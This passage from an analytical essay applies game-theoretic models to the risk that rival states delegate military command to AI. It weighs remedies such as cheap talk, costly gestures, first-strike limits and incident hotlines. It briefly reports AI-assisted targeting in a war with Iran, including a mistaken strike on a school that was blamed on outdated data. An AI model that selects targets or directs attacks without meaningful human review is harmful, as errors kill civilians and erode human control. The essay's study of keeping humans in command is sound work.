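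The American documents also make it less clear which game the two countries are playing. Hegseth wants "Military AI Dominance", and Trump wants a "decisive and enduring" advantage. In the worked example, the benefit of being ahead is m, the gain from being the only side to delegate. If m were larger than c, the United States would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and proof of Chinese restraint would not slow it down. Slogans are weak evidence of the size of m, and a country can adopt AI without delegating to it. Still, a Chinese official who read these documents would have some reason to doubt that Washington prefers human control on both sides.

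### High command

There is much less evidence of delegation in high command than in weapons. The closest thing to it in Hegseth's strategy is Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. "Decision support" suggests that officers would still decide, but if agents did the work at every stage, those officers might have to rely almost entirely on what the agents gave them.

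The war with Iran shows how quickly this kind of support can operate. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That figure does not show how long officers spent on each attack, because they may have chosen many of the targets before the war. The use of AI to identify targets drew scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that they had listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. People can make the same mistake without AI, though they may be more likely to catch it if they have time to check.

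Annett and Giordano believe that the spread of commercial language models through the Pentagon's networks is a sign of a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority". They may be right, but officers' access to a model doesn't show that they follow its advice.

American rules would do little to prevent or reveal such a change, because the Department of Defense directive does not cover planning software. The Senate's language on planning attacks would begin to fill this gap if it became law.

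Delegation in a headquarters could also happen without anyone choosing it. If commanders have to include AI in every exercise to protect their budgets, their staffs will get less practice at planning without it and may in time be unable to reject its plans. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, seem to have had a similar worry. The Senate bill includes their proposal that the Pentagon study how using AI affects "essential warfighter skills".

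## What can stop a delegation spiral

In the worked example, a state keeps human control as long as p, the chance that its rival has delegated, is below (c − m)/(d − m). A remedy can lower p, or it can raise that threshold by changing what the state stands to gain or lose. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time from the original values (c = 4, m = 1, d = 10).

| Change | Highest p at which the state keeps human control |
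|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The slower side loses less (d falls to 5) | 75% |
| Delegating costs more (c rises to 6) | 56% |
| Delegating alone gains nothing (m falls to 0) | 40% |

Most diplomacy about AI in command tries to lower p, which is hard because no government can see inside its rival's headquarters. A state can change its own d and c largely by itself, and these changes improve the threshold more than a change in m does.

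### Promises that cost nothing

Baliga and Sjöström found that promises can prevent most arms races in the model behind the cascade, even when making them requires no sacrifice. A promise to keep officers in command is of this kind. A government that plans to delegate has as much reason to make this promise as one that intends to keep it, since both want the rival to hold back.

In their version with talk, each government announces either restraint or toughness before it chooses. Which announcement it makes depends on its c, the cost of delegating:

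- States with the lowest c announce restraint and then delegate. They include the few that would delegate whatever the rival did.
- States with a slightly higher c talk tough. They care most about matching the rival, and tough talk tells them what the rival will do. If both sides talk tough, both keep human control, because a state set on delegating would have posed as peaceful. If only one does, both delegate.
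- All other states announce restraint, and they keep their word if the rival announces it too.

Suppose m is only 0.1, c is spread evenly from 0 to 9, and d is 10. The tough talkers are the states with c between 1.79 and 2.17. After both governments promise restraint, each sees a 21 percent chance that the other is lying, which justifies delegating only if its own c is below 2.15. The honest states all have a c above 2.17, so this fear does not lead them to delegate. The tough talkers would have spread the fear, but they have already identified themselves by talking tough.

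The table applies Baliga and Sjöström's equations to several values of m. Without talk, both states would delegate every time.

| m | States that would delegate regardless | Both keep human control | Only one delegates | Both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 39% | 32% | 29% |

This pattern of announcements breaks down when m is above about 0.86, so it could not help two states with the original m of 1. Even when it works, some honest states trust a liar and lose d. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can avoid this, because a state set on delegating will never admit it. Every kind of state still does better on average than it would without talk.

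This remedy needs no verification, but both governments have to take the announcements seriously. They could instead ignore them and delegate as before. The equations have a second solution in which talk prevents the race only about half the time, even if almost nobody is set on delegating.

Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of talk in history. In 1912 Britain sincerely proposed a pause in building battleships, but Germany took a hard line and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, a promise he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan talked tough, calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since almost any negotiation would fit one of the three kinds.

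Acharya and Ramsay reach a much more pessimistic result. In their model, the two states' readings of the strategic situation differ slightly, and a higher reading favours restraint. They find that no message can persuade a state to keep human control. Suppose one could, and that 3 is the lowest reading at which any state keeps human control. A rival with a reading just below 3 plans to delegate but still wants the first state to hold back, so it sends the same message. Because the first state knows this, it learns nothing from the message.

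In Baliga and Sjöström's model, some states would rather know what the rival will do than have the best chance of its restraint, so different states say different things. States do not differ in this way in Acharya and Ramsay's model. Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk fails in one version of their model whatever the states can say, and that it fails in other versions if only one side speaks and has a limited set of messages.

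They also prove that talk fails when both sides can choose between two messages, but the proof holds only if being caught out does enough harm. With c at 4 and m at 1, d must be above 25. They do not know whether talk could help when d is lower, or with more messages.

Rival militaries are probably unsure of two things about each other's AI. A Chinese official, for example, may wonder how much American generals trust their software and how well it would perform in a war. Talks are more likely to settle the first question than the second. It would therefore make sense for officials to discuss what they fear from their own systems, although they may worry that admitting such fears would make them look weak.

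### Gestures that cost something

A gesture is more convincing if an untrustworthy state would not make it. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd modelled two states that meet twice, with more at stake the second time. Benign states would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while hostile states would rather exploit it. For the first step to build trust, it must be large enough that a hostile state will not fake goodwill to win a bigger prize later, but small enough that a benign state will take the risk.

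Yoder and Haynes give a set of payoffs for this game. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other state, and these values are reversed for a hostile state. Either kind of state gets −1 from being exploited and 0 from mutual defection. The table shows the size of a convincing first step under these payoffs, as a share of the main stakes.

| Initial chance that the rival is benign | A hostile state would fake any step smaller than | A benign state would not risk a step larger than |
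|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% |

Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a convincing step, however little they trust each other. That is true in every row, but the range of steps that work becomes very narrow when trust is low. At 5 percent trust, the step has to be worth between 10 and 11 percent of the main stakes, and no government can measure stakes or trust that precisely.

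Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem" and credit it to Evan Montgomery (2006), among others. In this view, frightened states find convincing gestures too dangerous, while safe states risk too little for their gestures to prove much. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, reassurance worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But even the most credible gestures left players quite unsure of each other.

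The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of this approach in 1962. He wanted one side to announce a series of small conciliatory steps, carry them out on schedule whether or not the other side had agreed, and invite a response. If the rival reciprocated, the next steps could be larger. The first side would keep its ability to retaliate throughout, so misjudging the rival would not be fatal.

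In a speech at American University in June 1963, President John F. Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. Ten days after the speech, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections, so the gesture led to agreement only on tests that each side could detect from outside.

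In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. An invasion of Western Europe would have required those tanks, so giving them up was good evidence that the Soviet Union wasn't planning one. The weak Soviet economy gave Gorbachev another reason for the cuts, but it does not explain why he chose the forces that most worried NATO. He had started with steps at home, such as releasing dissidents, which increased Western trust without making the Soviet Union easier to attack.

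A government that wanted to prove its officers were in command would struggle to find an equivalent of the tank divisions. The gesture would have to be visible and do more harm to a state that relied on AI than to one that did not. A command exercise held without AI in front of foreign observers would come close, because a staff that depended on its software would perform badly. But the hosts could train one staff to work without AI just for these exercises.

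Troop withdrawals are easier to see, and they suggest that a rival does not plan to attack. They are less direct evidence about p, the probability that the rival has delegated, because a peaceful government might delegate out of fear. Withdrawals can still help by giving the other side more time before a battle starts, which lowers d. Inspections and guarantees built into chips would give more direct evidence about p, but they cannot show how officers in a headquarters use the software's advice.

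### When power or leaders change

A convincing gesture may not remain convincing. Patell and Guest, writing about American promises not to threaten rivals' survival, give two reasons. First, American power may grow, and consequences that would deter the United States from breaking a promise today may seem trivial once AI has made it much richer and stronger. Second, American aims may change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

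Simply spending money on reassurance may fail. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 50 to a restrained state. An aggressive state that expects to dominate its rival later might value the same period of peace at 100. It would then match whatever the restrained state was willing to pay to look peaceful, so the spending would not show a rival which kind of state it faced.

A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word is more useful. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. They admit that this is far outside normal policy, and that a state powerful enough to dominate others might take its chips back by force. The arrangement also depends on someone noticing the violation, which is the main difficulty with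 delegation.

Delegating command to AI is less tempting than world domination, so a promise not to delegate may need less to back it up. But the gain from delegating could grow as AI improves. A gesture that outweighs that gain in 2026 might be too small in 2030, when machine-led forces may be much better.

Patell and Guest think that continuing diplomacy can partly solve the problem of changing aims, because each meeting provides fresh evidence of those aims. This is a reason to prefer regular small gestures to one large one. Osgood also favoured a series, but his reason was that it lets each side limit its risk.

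### Making it safer to be slower

A state that can survive being the slower side can keep its officers in charge at a much higher probability p that its rival has delegated. This makes it less important to find out whether the rival has done so, and the state can build this ability without the rival's permission or honesty.

Such protection can also make the rival less likely to delegate. In the earlier cascade, with c spread evenly from 0 to 9 and m at 1, both states always delegate if d is 10 for each. If A protects its forces well enough to cut its own d to 5, and B knows this, A delegates 29 percent of the time and B 40 percent. B is as vulnerable as before, with its d still at 10, but it has less reason to fear that A will delegate out of fear. If B did not know about the protection, it would still delegate every time, and A would do so 56 percent of the time. A therefore has good reason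 to let B see the protection, and shelters or spare command posts are much easier to show than rules about software.

The most important protection for nuclear forces is the ability to retaliate after an attack, which also reduces the appeal of automation, as Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He notes that some countries run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command networks, so an attack in a conventional war could put nuclear weapons at risk. Separating the networks would let a government lose part of the conventional network without fearing for the nuclear one.

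AI could itself support human control by giving leaders more time. Horowitz suggests that if software recognised a missile launch sooner, it could restore some of the minutes lost to faster missiles, and leaders might use them to question the warning. The extra minutes help only if leaders use them to think, rather than to launch sooner.

Survivable nuclear weapons are less help in theatre command, where the pressure to delegate is strongest, because a hidden submarine cannot rescue a headquarters that is losing a conventional campaign hour by hour. To lower d there, a military needs forces that can suffer a defeat on the first day and still avoid losing the war. It could disperse its aircraft, use decoys, store more ammunition, and train local commanders to keep fighting without contact with headquarters. Iran's ability to keep fighting for months under rapid American strikes suggests that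 such measures can work even for a much weaker country.

Protective measures are also expensive, and a general may prefer faster software that costs less. Some also frighten the other side. Extra missiles would make a state safer but could be used to attack, and missile defences could weaken the rival's ability to retaliate. Shelters, decoys and buried cables are much closer to Jervis's example of bars on the windows, which protect the owner without endangering others.

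### Limits on first-strike forces

The gain from delegating alone, m, depends on what a faster headquarters can do with its forces. Being an hour faster might decide the war if a surprise attack could destroy the rival's missiles and command posts, but would matter much less otherwise. Limits on accurate missiles based near a rival's territory, or on other weapons suited to such an attack, would therefore reduce m for the state that accepts them. They would also reduce d for its rival, which would have less to fear from being slow.

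Lowering m alone does little, because with d at 10 even a tiny m sets off the whole cascade. But if the limits halve m to 0.5 and also cut d to 8, the share that delegates falls to 33 percent. Lowering m also makes promises more useful, because Baliga and Sjöström's peaceful outcome becomes more likely as fewer states want to delegate regardless of what others do. Arms limits and talks may therefore work better together than separately.

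These limits need verification, but inspectors would have to check only weapons, not software. Satellites can count missile silos, bombers and submarines, and inspectors can examine launchers. The United States and Russia used both methods to verify the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. Limits on small drones would be harder to check because a country can build them in ordinary factories and hide them in large numbers.

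The greater difficulty is political. New START, the last of the START treaties, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. It doubts that a model designed for two superpowers can work for three, and notes that nuclear-armed states are putting more effort into deterrence than cooperation. A government that wants military dominance will also see a high m as an advantage to preserve.

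A strong state may gain by not threatening its rival's retaliatory forces. According to Horowitz, countries that doubt their ability to retaliate may be the least willing to sign an agreement on human control, because an automatic trigger is more valuable to them. If the United States wants China to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, it has some interest in China feeling confident that it could retaliate. American politicians would find this position hard to defend in public, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar reasoning when they limited missile defences in 1972.

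### Making governments more aware of the risks

Governments that underestimate what their own AI could do wrong will set c too low. In the worked example, raising c from 4 to 6 makes delegation worthwhile only when p is above 56 percent. Raising c can also stop the cascade from starting. The cascade begins with fear of states whose c is below m, because they want to delegate whatever their rival does. If everyone knew that no such state existed, neither government would have this fear, but both could still delegate if each firmly expected the other to.

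Training officers is one way to correct excessive trust in AI. Horowitz describes research he did with Lauren Kahn in which people with little knowledge and experience of AI tended to trust it too much. Officers who had seen command software fail in exercises would probably be slower to let it run a campaign. A government can train its own forces this way without any agreement or verification.

A government could also tell its rival about accidents. News of a failure would give both militaries a reason for caution, and a rival that knows the government has a high c has less to fear from it. However, militaries usually hide their failures because an enemy could use the details to attack the same weakness.

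It is less clear that shared safety standards would help. Perry World House expects AI's commercial origins to help agreements, since companies' testing practices are already partly public. It also thinks militaries adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. Horowitz suggests sharing safety methods that do not improve military capabilities, like the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but admits it is unclear how this would work for AI.

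But better standards could encourage delegation. A test that reveals faults raises c until engineers fix them, and then c falls. If engineers make command software twice as reliable, a government has less reason to fear handing decisions to it. The standards would still prevent accidents, but they would not necessarily keep people in command. To do that, the rules would have to require officers to make the decisions even when the software had passed every test.

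Domestic law can impose such a requirement and make breaking it politically damaging. A rival can also read a public law and see when a legislature repeals it. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could strengthen its control over decisions to use force and over covert operations. They warn that the wording matters. An unsuccessful 2014 bill covered combat that involved "members of the armed forces" and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a fast attack by machines.

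A law is weaker evidence about what happens in a headquarters. Officers could obey it by approving plans they had not read, and classified programmes might escape proper scrutiny. A law also means less where the ruling party controls the courts and the legislature, as in China. Even so, American lawmakers can benefit from a law that keeps their own military from delegating carelessly, whether or not China has a similar one. Patell and Guest add that a new rule on autonomy could alarm a rival if it seemed to reveal a secret breakthrough in AI.

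### Hotlines and incident agreements

Rivals can also agree on how to behave when something goes wrong. These agreements, known as confidence-building measures, include hotlines, notice of exercises and rules for military encounters. Most don't limit the weapons each side can build or use.

The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their ships and aircraft had been following each other at close range for years, and some had collided. The agreement required commanders to keep a safe distance, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, and set up regular meetings where the two navies discussed incidents. Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

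The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not need inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship had come too close. Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which states would share information about the systems they deploy and warn each other about accidents. But outsiders cannot observe how autonomous a system is, and a state would have trouble proving that a software failure was an accident. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

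The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 belongs to the same tradition. At an earlier meeting in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". According to the American account of the later summit, the next exchange of views would take place by November, and there would be a separate channel for incidents.

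Lonergan would judge these arrangements by whether they make the two countries more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, they could be worthwhile even if neither government learned who makes decisions in the other's headquarters. She argues that they are not arms control, since they do not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them.

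In the worked example, an incident channel mainly reduces x, the extra loss if two automated forces set each other off. If a software fault made an American drone swarm attack a Chinese ship, a quick and credible explanation might persuade China not to treat the attack as the start of a war. But a lower x also makes it safer to copy a rival's delegation. With the original numbers, copying is a mistake if x is above 6, so a channel that reduced x from 7 to 5 would remove the reason not to copy.

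The two countries should probably accept that trade, because an accidental war would be far worse than somewhat more automation. They could limit the side effect by each agreeing to name an officer who can halt the forces involved while the two governments talk. A hotline helps little if the forces act before anyone can answer it, or if the person who answers cannot stop them.
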